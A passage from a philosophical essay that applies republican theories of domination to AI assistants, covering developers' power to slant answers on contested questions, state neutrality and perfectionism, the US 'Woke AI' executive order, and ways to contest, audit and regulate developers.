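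This contrast doesn't cleanly separate AI from the media. *Flood the Zone with Shit* describes press reports that Musk, after buying X, ordered its engineers to boost his own posts so that they almost always appeared near the top of his followers' feeds. Users could see the posts but not the change that had put them there. That much hidden control over what people read seems as objectionable in the owner of a media company as in the owner of an AI assistant. The complaint therefore extends to some media owners and a few clergy. It would prove too much only if it extended to every columnist and Sunday-school teacher, but most of them have no unchecked power to mislead anyone for long.

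### Is the real evil inferiority?

Kolodny thinks that republicans are wrong about what makes it bad to have a master. In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, Kolodny (2022) starts from familiar complaints that people's rights against invasion and their interest in better lives don't fully explain. He suggests that the unexplained part, the "stubborn residue", is a claim not to be the inferior of another natural individual. Inferiority can consist of differences in power, authority or regard, according to a review of his book *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2024). As Pettit reports, Kolodny finds such differences much less objectionable when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

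This theory is awkward for critics of AI companies because it implies that a company, which isn't a natural individual, can't be anyone's superior. Kolodny calls the idea of ranking below a collective body "a kind of category mistake". Pettit agrees that a company can't subordinate people, though he thinks it can still dominate them.

Users might, however, object to standing below the people who run the company. Kolodny says that the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people, and that citizens can object to standing below the officials who decide what it does. He wasn't writing about companies, but the reasoning seems to carry over. A Grok user could object to standing below Musk. It is harder to say whom a ChatGPT user stands below, because dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed to its specification.

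Even if the woman could name them, her complaint would be weak. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a difference in power makes someone an inferior only if it shows up in how people act or feel. The stronger party must use or welcome the power in a way that the weaker party notices, or the weaker party must submit to it, for example by being afraid or grateful. The woman has probably never heard of the people who write the specification, and she neither fears nor flatters them. She can also stop using the assistant. On this view, there is little wrong with her using an assistant whose owner is unchecked.

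Pettit replies with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If her problem were only subordination, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretting his power. Nora could also solve it by refusing to submit. Pettit points out that this would make the weaker party partly to blame for her own subordination. On Pettit's view, Nora needs the law to change, whatever she and Torvald feel.

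The reply works even better for assistants than for marriages. Defiance might change how Nora and Torvald treat each other, but defying OpenAI won't help the woman using its assistant notice that a summary has left out half the arguments, because deception doesn't require her to submit.

Kolodny also argues that the concern with domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, one about being safe from invasion and the other about social hierarchy. The two can be separated in the case of a prime minister who asks an AI assistant to summarise the arguments about a bill on assisted dying. She doesn't rank below anyone at the company that made the assistant, but if nobody can stop the company from slanting the summary, she has much the same reason to object as any other user. Kolodny could reply that she just wants to be safe from deception. That may be so, but then the complaint about assistants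 is explained by the wish to be safe from other people's power rather than by hierarchy, which is most of what Pettit needs to show.

Kolodny's account handles influence that involves no deception better than Pettit's does. Sofia Alexandratos objects that Kolodny neglects the shared customs and ideas that shape people's lives. He answers that if some people have more opportunity than others to influence those ideas, they have greater power over others, and that the natural remedy is to give everyone equal influence. A small group of employees at an AI developer who set the tone in which millions of people discuss dying would have this kind of advantage. Pettit's definition of interference mostly misses influence through tone, so a critic worried about such influence should borrow from Kolodny. However, equal influence is a very demanding remedy, and it would also count against popular novelists.

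### Is the influence too weak?

Benn and Lazar doubt that automated influence seriously wrongs individuals. They are writing about targeted advertising and the systems that recommend posts and videos, which have only a small chance of changing what any one person does but can still have a decisive effect on a large group. They call this *stochastic manipulation*. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum on assisted dying, and slanted content causes one in a hundred to switch to the side it favors. Each voter was very unlikely to be affected, but 100,000 votes have moved, which changes the margin by 200,000.

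Benn and Lazar argue that an attempt at manipulation shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to work than when it is almost sure to. In their example, someone tries the same unpromising trick on 25 people and fools one. If this wronged the victim as gravely as a trick that was almost certain to succeed, and if failed attempts are nearly as bad as successful ones, the other 24 would have nearly as serious a complaint as the victim of an almost certain trick. Benn and Lazar find that implausible. They conclude that the main problem with stochastic manipulation is the power it gives a few people over whole populations.

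Although the argument is about how badly an attempt wrongs someone, and domination is about power, the argument still causes trouble for republicans, because a company whose attempts fail 99 times in 100 can hardly interfere with a particular person at will. Helder, whose master's thesis defends the republican view against Benn and Lazar, concedes this about advertising but argues that platforms dominate individuals by controlling the information they see. YouTube and LinkedIn choose what to show people in order to keep them on the site, and users can't effectively challenge those choices.

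In his reply, Helder treats power as arbitrary if it fails to serve people's interests, if they can't contest it, or if they can't hold anyone to account for it. These conditions are broad, and by themselves they don't show that choosing what to display is interference, since a bookshop also fills its window with what will sell. The argument works better for assistants, because a slanted summary misrepresents its source, which a shop window ordinarily doesn't do.

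A slanted summary is also more likely to succeed than an advertisement, which rarely gets anyone to buy the product. The summary can interfere with the woman without changing her mind, and it will mislead most people who trust it. By Benn and Lazar's own reasoning, a method so likely to work wrongs each person more seriously. Even by the test of persuasion, conversational AI had much larger effects in experiments, at least at first, than Benn and Lazar attribute to advertising.

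Their point about populations still matters because it applies to people who never use an assistant. Hamilton notes that leaving social media doesn't free anyone from its influence on elections. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may have to live under a law on assisted dying that its users helped to pass. The developer hasn't misrepresented anything to her, so her complaint is that a company had far more say than she did over a decision that citizens should make as equals.

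Benn and Lazar describe a further harm that can occur even if the influence doesn't work. People tend to think that they are immune to it and that others aren't, and they stop listening to opponents whose opinions they attribute to manipulation. Benn and Lazar compare the situation to a water supply that may be contaminated with something that puts people under outside control, when the only company able to test it won't publish the results. Even-handed answers don't remove the suspicion, because each person sees only their own, but outside checks that everyone can see might. The theory of domination explains this harm, while complaints about content miss it, because the harm comes from a power that nobody can inspect, even if no manipulation occurs.

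### Whether domination replaces the other complaints

The complaint about domination can't replace the complaint about manipulation, because it depends on manipulation being objectionable. A power to interfere is objectionable only if there is something wrong with interfering, and an assistant interferes with its users mainly by misleading them. If there were nothing wrong with slanted summaries, users would have no reason to object to a company's power to produce them. The other complaints are also needed because an assistant can be careless, cruel or unfair to one side even when its owner's power is properly checked.

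Domination explains better than coercion, partiality or manipulation why good behaviour doesn't fully settle the matter, but that is only part of what worries people about assistants. If the woman discovers that an assistant hid half the arguments from her, she will first complain, rightly, that it misled her. If the developer then apologises and gives her a fair summary, she can still ask what would stop the developer from doing it again.

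## Whether freedom from domination requires neutral assistants

People who worry about assistants' moral influence often ask for neutral answers. Republican theorists already have a similar debate about governments. They disagree about whether a state that protects its citizens from domination must also be neutral about how they should live.

Pettit thinks the state should be neutral. Governments constantly interfere with people by taxing and punishing them, and in his view they avoid dominating anyone only if citizens can force them to serve interests that everybody shares. Moen (2023) explains in *Republicanism as critique of liberalism* that Pettit counts an interest as shared if people can admit to it in public without embarrassment, because it is compatible with treating others as free and equal. An interest in being safe from assault meets this test, but an interest in having everybody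 attend Mass doesn't, so a state that promoted Catholicism would be using its power over non-Catholics for a purpose they don't share.

Pettit also thinks that non-domination is a primary good, something people want whatever else they want. A state can therefore promote it without deciding which way of life is better. Rawls, whose idea of public reason requires much the same restraint from legislators, saw no basic conflict between republicanism and his own liberalism.

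### Five principles for a state

Pettit's co-author Lovett is less sure that republicans can be neutral. *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, a draft paper by Lovett and Whitfield (2013), sets out three perfectionist principles, under which the state should encourage better ways of life or discourage worse ones, and two principles of neutrality. The last column of the table below applies each principle to an assistant.

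| Principle | What the state should do | An assistant that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong perfectionism | Encourage the one correct way of life and discourage all others | Steers every user towards, say, a humanist life |
| Moderate perfectionism | Encourage the best way of life, discourage bad ones and leave the rest alone | Recommends humanism, accepts most religions and argues against racism |
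| Weak perfectionism | Discourage bad ways of life | Argues against racism |
| Moderate neutrality | Never encourage one conception of the good without leaving people a reasonable range of choice | May argue against racism but takes no side between humanism and religion |
| Strong neutrality | Never aim to encourage or discourage any way of life | Doesn't argue even against racism |

Lovett and Whitfield say that moderate neutrality is compatible with weak perfectionism but rules out moderate perfectionism. Their wording doesn't quite rule it out, because a state that encouraged one way of life as best and left a dozen others alone would seem to leave people a reasonable range of choice. The principle excludes moderate perfectionism only if it forbids the state to favour any acceptable way of life over another, which is the interpretation used in the table.

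All five principles are about what the state is trying to do. A law requiring humane slaughter may raise the price of kosher food and so make a Jewish life slightly harder, even if the legislators cared only about animals. Any system of property makes some ways of life easier than others. Even free speech has this effect, because some ways of life lose followers when people can compare them with the alternatives. Lovett and Whitfield conclude that no sensible political doctrine can guarantee neutral effects. An assistant can't guarantee them either. Even a perfectly fair account of both sides of assisted dying may weaken a tradition in which people are supposed to ask a priest instead of weighing the arguments themselves.

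### How much perfectionism republicans can rule out

If the state should minimise domination, it has a reason to discourage any way of life that involves intending to dominate others. Lovett and Whitfield therefore think republicans must accept at least one weak perfectionist principle, which means rejecting strong neutrality.

It is harder to say whether they may go further. Some republicans admire a life of active politics and civic virtue, and a population that lived that way might well suffer less domination. A state could promote this life strongly, by discouraging all others, or moderately, by encouraging it and discouraging only lives spent dominating people. Lovett and Whitfield look for a republican objection by examining three things any perfectionist must assume: that the policy would work, that no more important principle forbids it, and that we can tell better lives from worse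 ones.

They don't expect much from attacking the first assumption. Incentives change what people do in many ways, and probably how they live as well.

Attacking the second produces a good objection to the strong policy. A state would need to be much more powerful and intrusive to discourage every life except the political one, and it could easily create more domination than it removed. People unsuited to politics might also become outcasts, whom employers and neighbours could dominate more easily. Neither objection seems to defeat the moderate policy, which leaves most lives alone. Republicans can refuse to encourage particular ways of life that would make domination worse, such as forms of Christianity that advise people to accept it passively, without rejecting moderate perfectionism in general.

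Rawls attacks the third assumption. He thinks the evidence about how to live is complex and reasonable people weigh it differently, so none of them has good grounds for thinking their own judgment sounder than everyone else's. Lovett and Whitfield say republicans can't borrow this argument, because republicans usually defend non-domination by claiming that people can't flourish without it, which is already a claim about what is good for human beings. The draft concludes that republicans must either tolerate some moderate forms of perfectionism or abandon their main argument for non-domination.

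This last step is hasty. You can be sure that slavery stunts people's lives and still have no idea whether a monk lives better than a stockbroker. Lovett and Whitfield themselves point out that identifying only a few abhorrent ways of life would justify only weak perfectionism, and that a moderate perfectionist needs at least a rough ranking of the others. The republican claim about flourishing doesn't provide one. So republicans can use Rawls's doubts against moderate perfectionism, provided they don't extend those doubts to every claim about what is good for people.

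The article that Lovett and Whitfield eventually published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, in 2016, comes to a different conclusion. According to Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, they argue there that republicanism is neither neutral nor impartial, but that it is tolerant. It isn't neutral because a republican state will favour political engagement, for instance by making voting compulsory, subsidising people who run for office, or teaching children to love republican institutions. It isn't impartial because it can't justify its policies to everyone who is willing to cooperate on fair terms. Some women, for example, can't live the life they believe in "unless subordinate to the unaccountable authority of a husband". But it can be tolerant, because it can encourage some worthwhile ways of life without placing special disadvantages on the others. ("Worthwhile"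 excludes ways of life that are hostile to equal respect.)

Lovett and Whitfield argued in the draft only that republicans couldn't rule out favouring some ways of life, but in the article they argue that republicans will have to favour some, and they add a limit on how republicans may do so.

### Moen's dilemma

Moen argues that a state can't be neutral while promoting a freedom more demanding than the freedom from prevention that Carter and Kramer defend. Pettit has always presented republican freedom as more demanding than theirs, so Moen thinks Pettit can keep his neutrality only by giving up that extra demand.

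Carter and Kramer measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her. A law against assault removes a few combinations, since you can no longer hit people and be sure of staying out of prison, but it adds many more, because people who needn't fear assault can go where they like. A state trying to maximise freedom in this sense would therefore enforce people's rights reliably. People whose rights are reliably enforced can also look one another in the eye, which is enough to pass Pettit's test. Carter and Kramer's ideal and Pettit's therefore support the same institutions. In *Eliminating Terms of Confusion*, Moen similarly argues that Pettit and Rawls defend the same arrangements on the same grounds.

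To demand something different, Pettit would have to call for stronger protection that would keep people safe even if officials and neighbours came to want very different things. Moen thinks such protection depends on how vigilant citizens are. Pettit asks them only for what he calls virtual control. They can get on with their lives as long as they are ready to protest when "the red lights go on". Stronger protection would require active control. Citizens would have to look for abuses of power and watch one another to make sure everyone else did too. They would admire the vigilant and look down on the indifferent. The monk would have a hard time in such a society, and a state that fostered it wouldn't be neutral.

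Pettit rejects active control for two reasons. Officials who feel trusted tend to behave better, and a state that tried to make people more virtuous than they want to be would cause more domination than it prevented. Moen replies that trust may make abuse less likely but doesn't take away anyone's power to commit it, which is what Pettit says about the kindly master. As for the second reason, a state could use civic education and nudges rather than force.

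Republicans can accept that they want the same institutions as liberals, because recommending the same laws as a rival ideal is no objection to their own. Moen's dilemma damages Pettit's claim that republicans ask more of governments than liberals do, but Pettit can still hold that non-domination is compatible with neutrality. Moen allows that this moderate version of republicanism may suit a modern society well.

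They can also question whether encouraging vigilance is perfectionist. Weithman (2004) argues in *Political Republicanism and Perfectionist Republicanism* that republicans who try to be as restrained as Rawls can't sustain the civic virtues they rely on. By Moen's account, Weithman thinks republicans can promote these virtues only by claiming that civic-mindedness is good in itself for the people who have it. Moen disagrees, arguing that a state can value civic-mindedness purely for the protection it provides. A government that urges people to vote for this reason is like one that urges them to get vaccinated. It is trying to change what they do, so it breaches strong neutrality, but it doesn't claim that vaccinated people lead nobler lives.

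The difference between virtual and active control matters in practice for AI assistants, because virtual control fails when nobody notices a slant, and most people who used the biased writing tools noticed nothing wrong. Somebody therefore has to actively look for slants. Moen's more demanding republican would want all users to do this, because anyone who leaves it to specialists depends on the specialists' goodwill. But it seems unreasonable to ask the woman to audit ChatGPT during her father's last weeks. It would be better to rely on specialists who are answerable to users. An assistant could also encourage people to check what it tells them. That would slightly favour an inquiring life over a trusting one, but the purpose, as with the vaccination campaign, would be to protect people.

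### From the state to a developer

Pettit's reason for wanting a neutral state doesn't apply to most developers. Unlike taxes and prison sentences, open argument isn't interference, so a developer doesn't need to justify it by a shared interest. A Catholic diocese may run a Catholic assistant for the same reason it may publish a newspaper. A developer becomes more like the state as its assistant becomes harder to avoid. If a benefits office requires people to use an assistant, that assistant is effectively an official and should be as neutral as one.

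Republican theorists object to strong perfectionism partly because a state would need new powers to suppress every way of life but one. A developer that wanted to turn its users into humanists, by contrast, already has the power it needs because it can write the system prompt, so a campaign for humanism wouldn't increase its power.

The worry about outcasts applies to developers more directly. Suppose the assistant most people consult treats devout believers as slightly backward. Some of their employers and in-laws may pick up the attitude, and the believers will then have to stay on good terms with people who look down on them. The developer will have made the believers easier for others to dominate, even though it doesn't dominate them itself. How serious this is depends on whether assistants can change the way people live, as Lovett and Whitfield assume governments can. In the persuasion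 experiments, people changed their opinions about policies, mostly temporarily, but there was no evidence of anyone taking up or leaving a religion.

Lovett and Whitfield's principle of toleration also applies quite well to AI assistants. Anthropic wants Claude to be curious and open-minded, and a user who talks to it every day may become a little more so. This mildly encourages one way of life. It would become intolerant if Claude gave worse help to users with other values. Claude should help someone plan a pilgrimage as carefully as a research trip, and it shouldn't give a shorter, cooler answer to a user who says she follows her church's teaching on assisted dying than to one who says she is still making up her mind.

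### Neutrality as a limit on discretion

The comparison of four assistants showed that neutrality is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent domination. A republican could still argue for a neutrality rule on the grounds that it leaves fewer decisions to the developer's discretion.

An instruction to "give a good answer about assisted dying" leaves nearly everything to the judgment of the people who train the assistant, while an instruction to "set out the main arguments on each side in terms that their supporters would accept" leaves them much less and gives outsiders something to test. A bishop and a humanist could mark the same hundred answers, and if the bishop kept finding his side misdescribed, the developer would need to explain why. People would still need a way to make the developer change the answers, but they could at least show that it had broken its own rule.

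However, a rule doesn't have to be neutral to limit discretion. The rule "Follow the published Catechism of the Catholic Church" limits a developer at least as tightly as a rule of neutrality, because the text is long and specific, and the developer can't amend it. Neutrality is vaguer, because someone has to decide which questions are open (as OpenAI does for its models), how many sides each one has, and how much space to give an argument that few people accept.

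Neutrality's advantage over the Catechism is that more people will help to enforce it. Lovett and Pettit think that citizens can restrain a government when each knows that the others will support them. If a Catholic assistant gets doctrine wrong, hardly anyone but Catholics will complain. If a neutral assistant slants one answer against a bishop and another against a humanist, both can complain under the same rule. Even if they disagree about assisted dying, each has a reason to back the other, because he may later need the rule himself. This matters little for a diocese's assistant but a good deal for ChatGPT, whose users hold widely differing moral views.

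A neutrality rule that nobody enforces may be worse than no rule. The experiment on economic misconceptions suggested that people are harder to persuade when they think an assistant is biased, and they will be less wary of one that its developer advertises as neutral. Promising neutrality also raises the standard the developer has to meet, because a slant that would otherwise be open advocacy becomes misrepresentation.

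### Users who defend subjecting others

Republicans can't want an assistant to be neutral about domination. Suppose a man tells an assistant that a wife should obey her husband and let him control her money and decide which friends she sees. On Lovett and Whitfield's weak principle, the assistant may tell him that this is wrong and try to change his mind. It should do so honestly, because it would be interfering with him if it misdescribed the religious tradition he appeals to or made up statistics about unhappy wives. If he then asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowledge, the assistant should refuse, because helping would make it one of the means by which he dominates her. That reason has little to do with his moral views.

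When a student asks for Aristotle's defence of slavery, an assistant should simply present it as strongly as Aristotle did, because the student is trying to understand a way of life built on domination rather than adopt it.

The answer is less clear for a woman who wants to live under her husband's authority, like those in Lovett and Whitfield's example. She isn't subjecting anybody else. Lovett and Whitfield say in their draft that republicans needn't discourage ways of life that accept domination but can't encourage them either. An assistant that followed this advice would neither congratulate her on her choice nor try to talk her out of it. It could explain fairly why some women choose such a marriage and why others come to regret it. It could also tell her what rights she would keep, including the right to leave. She might not welcome this last part, but it is accurate information about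 one of her options.

The weak principle is harder to apply when people disagree about what domination is. Lovett and Whitfield's standard examples of dominated people include slaves, and workers who have no legal protection in places where jobs are scarce. A café owner in such a place might ask an assistant for a contract that lets her dismiss staff whenever she likes. She could object that she intends to sell coffee, not to dominate anyone. The principle covers only ways of life that involve an intention to dominate, so it may not apply to her. But a trade unionist would say that the contract shows she does intend to dominate her staff. People have similar arguments about strict parents, prisons and unions.

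If a developer may oppose domination and also decide what counts as domination, it regains much of the discretion that a neutrality rule was supposed to remove. It would do better to have its assistant firmly oppose only those who claim a right to rule other adults without answering to them or letting them leave. The assistant should give the café owner her contract and explain accurately what it will mean for her staff.

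### Neutrality by government order

Neutrality rules can also come from a government. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains truth-seeking as being truthful and giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, though national security systems can be exempt, according to AGORA's summary of the order, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*.

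The order applies to what the government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. From a republican point of view, government purchasing is the right place to demand neutrality. Suppose the woman's father is a veteran, and she asks an assistant her question on the website of the government hospital that treats him. She is then dealing with the state, so Pettit's reasons for keeping the state neutral apply in full.

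The people who define neutrality all work for the executive branch. Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) reports that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had 120 days to write guidance in coordination with three other officials. OMB issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December, about three weeks late. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* gives 11 March 2026 as the deadline for agencies to revise their purchasing policies and mentions exemptions, including one for models that a contractor uses only incidentally for administration. The memorandum will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB's director intervenes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through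 unbiased AI principles*.

The rules have some force. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a guide from a company that sells AI products, adds that compliance affects eligibility and payment, and that agencies can end the contracts of companies that don't comply. These rules restrain a developer more than a promise to itself would, because the developer can't waive them.

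But the order isn't neutral about which bias to look for. Its opening section calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies that distort AI. It describes DEI as including the suppression or distortion of facts, and if agencies enforce only the ban on distorting facts, they will be policing misrepresentation, which defenders of republican freedom should welcome. At the signing, however, Trump complained of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A company that wants a contract can work out which slant its customer objects to, and it has much less reason to worry about the opposite slant. Supporters of the order might consider how they would feel if the next president kept its text but replaced DEI with Christian nationalism, and appointed new officials to decide what was neutral.

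Users and outside critics have much less say. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. According to GovWhitePapers' *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memorandum does require ways for users to give feedback, so the veteran's daughter may be able to report a slanted answer. Being able to report it is useful, but it doesn't check anyone's power unless someone independent of both the vendor and the White House has to act on her report.

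The order could also affect people who never use a government website. A developer can write a separate system prompt for federal agencies, but if it retrains its model to satisfy them, it may well sell the retrained model to everybody. Trump also urged all American companies, not just federal contractors, to reject what he called "poisonous Marxism in our technology". A developer with large federal contracts would have good reason to stay in the administration's favour, much as a slave has reason to flatter his master. Its answers to users would then depend partly on what the company expected to please the president, which isn't obviously better than depending on what OpenAI thinks is fair.

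## Contestation and transparency as republican requirements

The woman with the dying father depends on people who don't have to be accountable to her, whether a company or a government decides what counts as a fair answer about assisted dying. Pettit's remedy is to give people in her position some power over those they depend on, which he calls *antipower*. In a passage from *Freedom as Antipower* that Hamilton quotes, Pettit lists three ways to do this: protect weaker people against the resources of the stronger, regulate how the stronger use those resources, or give the weaker new resources of their own.

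A right to sue over misleading summaries would protect the woman. A rule against changing an assistant's instructions without outside review would regulate OpenAI. A public service that tested assistants and took up users' complaints would give her a resource she lacks now. These measures depend on one another, because a right to sue is little use to someone who can't find out she was misled.

### Citizens as editors

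Pettit worked out in most detail how people could have such power over governments. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit 2002) gives citizens two roles. Through elections, they act together as the law's authors, which keeps the government from overlooking good policies. Individually or in groups, they also act as its editors, who can challenge decisions that serve a faction instead of the public and so stop bad policies that a majority or a well-connected elite has slipped in.

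Users who could effectively challenge an AI assistant's answers would have the same kinds of power over them that a newspaper editor has over articles. An editor sometimes rejects or rewrites an article, but more often writers guess what she would object to and leave it out. Even when she changes nothing, she could have stopped the article, so she shares responsibility for it and has the virtual control that Pettit wants citizens to have. Similarly, most users would never complain, but the developer would avoid slants it expected to have to correct, and fair answers would no longer depend only on the developer's goodwill.

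People can challenge a government by argument rather than by force only if there are reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, even if they weigh them differently. The government must also make clear what it is doing and how it justifies it, and people need forums that they trust to be impartial. Pettit cites evidence from Tom Tyler and his associates that people tend to accept a ruling if they think the process was fair, whether or not they like the result. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) adds that whoever hears a challenge must be separate from whoever made the decision, and that the challenger must have some prospect of changing it.

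In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) sorts citizens' means of controlling government into disciplinary ones, which limit officials through the constitution, contestatory ones, which let people challenge decisions, and selectional ones, which let them choose who holds office. ChatGPT's users don't choose who runs OpenAI, and republicans needn't demand that they do. Unlike a government, OpenAI doesn't make laws that everyone has to obey, so it can decide how to design its own product. The republican complaint is that it can mislead people without having to answer to them, and giving users the power to challenge its decisions would meet that complaint.

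Applied to a developer's decisions about moral questions, Pettit's conditions suggest four tests:

1. Has the developer published the decision and its reasons?
2. Can outsiders verify that the model follows it?
3. Can the people affected object?
4. Must someone independent answer them, with the power to require a change?

### What publication achieves

Anthropic and OpenAI do fairly well at publishing how they want their models to behave. Anyone can read in the *Model Spec* that OpenAI wants balance on euthanasia but not on slavery, and can argue for drawing the line elsewhere. Anthropic writes in its constitution that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to asking whether a developer could tell users what an answer leaves out and still achieve its purpose. But the documents don't include Anthropic's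 narrower guidelines or the instructions that OpenAI's business customers add, and Anthropic doesn't apply its constitution to every model it trains for specialised uses.

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. A prompt mostly consists of orders, though, and people can argue with a decision much better if they know the reasons for it. Nor does it show what the model learned in training, and publishing it didn't prevent Grok's outburst of July 2025.

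Outsiders can partly verify that a model follows its developer's published specification. *SpecEval* reports tests of 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' specifications, which found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. Each developer's own models served as judges, because a company's assistant should at least satisfy the company's specification when the company's own model evaluates it. This is a sensible minimum, but a judge may share the faults it is supposed to find. If a developer's training has led its models to treat religious objections to assisted dying as mere opinions, the judge may approve a summary that does the same. Outsiders who see only the answers also can't tell whether a slant comes from the training data, the raters or a line that an employee recently added to the prompt.

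Better testing would help, but even perfect transparency wouldn't be a check on developers' power. Pettit quotes John Trenchard, an eighteenth-century English radical, who held that people are slaves "where their magistrates choose their own Rules", and a magistrate who publishes his rules still chooses them. If the kindly master pinned his house rules to the door, his slaves could plan their days more easily, but he could still take the list down whenever he liked.

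Publishing a specification can, however, help a real check to work. Pettit counts public opinion as a form of contestation when people know what standards to expect, watch for breaches and are willing to make a fuss, and when independent media compete to inform them. They needn't make a fuss often, because an authority that fears one will adjust in advance. Journalists and campaigners can learn from a published specification what standard to expect of a developer, so a breach is more likely to embarrass it. This works better when anyone can recognise a broken promise than when a company promises to be balanced and keeps that promise according to its own idea of balance.

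Maas, whose thesis includes a chapter called "Opening the Black Box of AI, Only to Be Disappointed", similarly argues that designers can't prevent domination just by making a system more explainable. An explanation of why ChatGPT gave the woman one answer rather than another would help her object, but she would still need someone to take her objection to.

### When developers ask the public

Developers have sometimes asked people what they want from assistants. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI system. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that roughly half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles but didn't adopt the full set for Claude. It later added one principle from the exercise,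 about respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution, which it has since replaced with a new document.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort, in which OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to difficult prompts and compared their judgments with its *Model Spec*. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and declined or postponed others.

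These exercises influenced the companies, and a thousand people can represent a large population if the organisers choose them well. But each company decided whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to act on. A master who surveys his slaves about the menu, and sometimes cooks what they prefer, treats them better but is still their master. Pettit thinks consultation is reliable only if governments have to do it impartially, "rather than seeking out the opinions of their friends". Maas wants participation with "teeth" and rejects schemes that involve the people affected on a merely voluntary basis.

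Suppose a developer promised to do whatever the public voted for. It would then face a difficulty that Pettit raises about government by referendum, which is that perfectly consistent voters can produce an inconsistent result. Imagine three people voting on these statements:

- *p*: An assistant should tell adults about all their legal medical options.
- *If p, then q*: If it should do that, it should tell them about assisted dying where that is legal.
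- *q*: An assistant should tell adults about assisted dying where that is legal.

| Voter | *p* | If *p*, then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Anna wants people to know their medical options but doesn't think assisted dying is medicine. Ben thinks it is medicine but wants doctors rather than machines to explain such options. Clara accepts all three statements. Each person is consistent, yet the majority has approved two of the statements and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit and Christian List proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent results for every pattern of votes while treating all voters and all issues even-handedly.

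Inconsistent rules are a particular problem for contestation. If the woman complains that the assistant wouldn't tell her what the law allows, she can cite the first two votes and the developer can cite the third. She can't show that the developer has broken its principles, because they require both answers. Somebody has to reconcile the votes, and in Anthropic's exercise the researchers combined similar statements and reworded them as training principles. They may have done this fairly, but it gave them back some of the discretion that asking the public was meant to reduce.

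Pettit concludes that citizens should mostly leave the writing of laws to representatives, whom others can press to be consistent. Something similar seems right for AI assistants. Public consultations help with the author's role, since a thousand people may think of something the staff have missed, as the principle about disability shows. They are much less useful for the editor's role, because the woman who gets a slanted summary needs someone to complain to at the time, whatever a sample of the public said the year before.

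### What audits and laws reach

Outside critics can publish damning test results, but they can't force a developer to change anything, whereas public authorities sometimes can. The EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission can demand information from these developers, order changes and impose fines, so it meets the requirement that challenges be answered independently more clearly than anything a developer has set up for itself.

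The Commission's power also comes close to covering value influence. The code of practice that accompanies the Act counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside loss of control over a model and help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and in many cases it calls for outside evaluators. An assistant that waged a covert campaign to change how Europeans think about dying would presumably count as harmful manipulation. A summary that gives one side five careful paragraphs and the other a sentence probably wouldn't, and the woman couldn't easily get the Commission to look at it. European law therefore covers the most dangerous value influence but leaves the subtler kind, which is harder to notice, largely up to developers.

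Illinois's bill SB 315 also relies on outside audits. How well such audits protect people's moral thinking depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who thoroughly checks a company's precautions against catastrophe could still approve an assistant that misdescribes Catholicism to every user who asks about it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it depends on the companies' willingness to keep it. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, had signed an agreement for the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor may find things that a company's staff have missed or kept quiet about, but republicans would regard the auditor as only an adviser if the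 company may ignore its findings.

The electoral commission may be a better model for auditing value influence. Pettit observes that politicians have an obvious interest in where constituency boundaries run, so many countries give that decision to a commission that parliament controls only at arm's length. The commission has to justify its boundaries by strict guidelines that all sides have accepted, and it faces an outcry if it can't. Developers have a comparable interest in whether their own summaries are judged fair. An audit commission could see the instructions an assistant is actually running on and a record of changes to them. It could give the assistant matched questions on contested subjects, have people from opposing sides mark the answers, and order the developer to correct those that misdescribe somebody's position.

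It would also need a way to handle complaints about an enormous number of private conversations. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that people could appeal an automated decision either to a human authority or to another automated system. They admit that a human authority brings back the discretion that automation was supposed to remove. A second AI system could at least review every complaint, and the commission's staff could examine the patterns it found. But if the developer supplied that system, complaints would go back to the company that caused them.

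### Developers that operate everywhere

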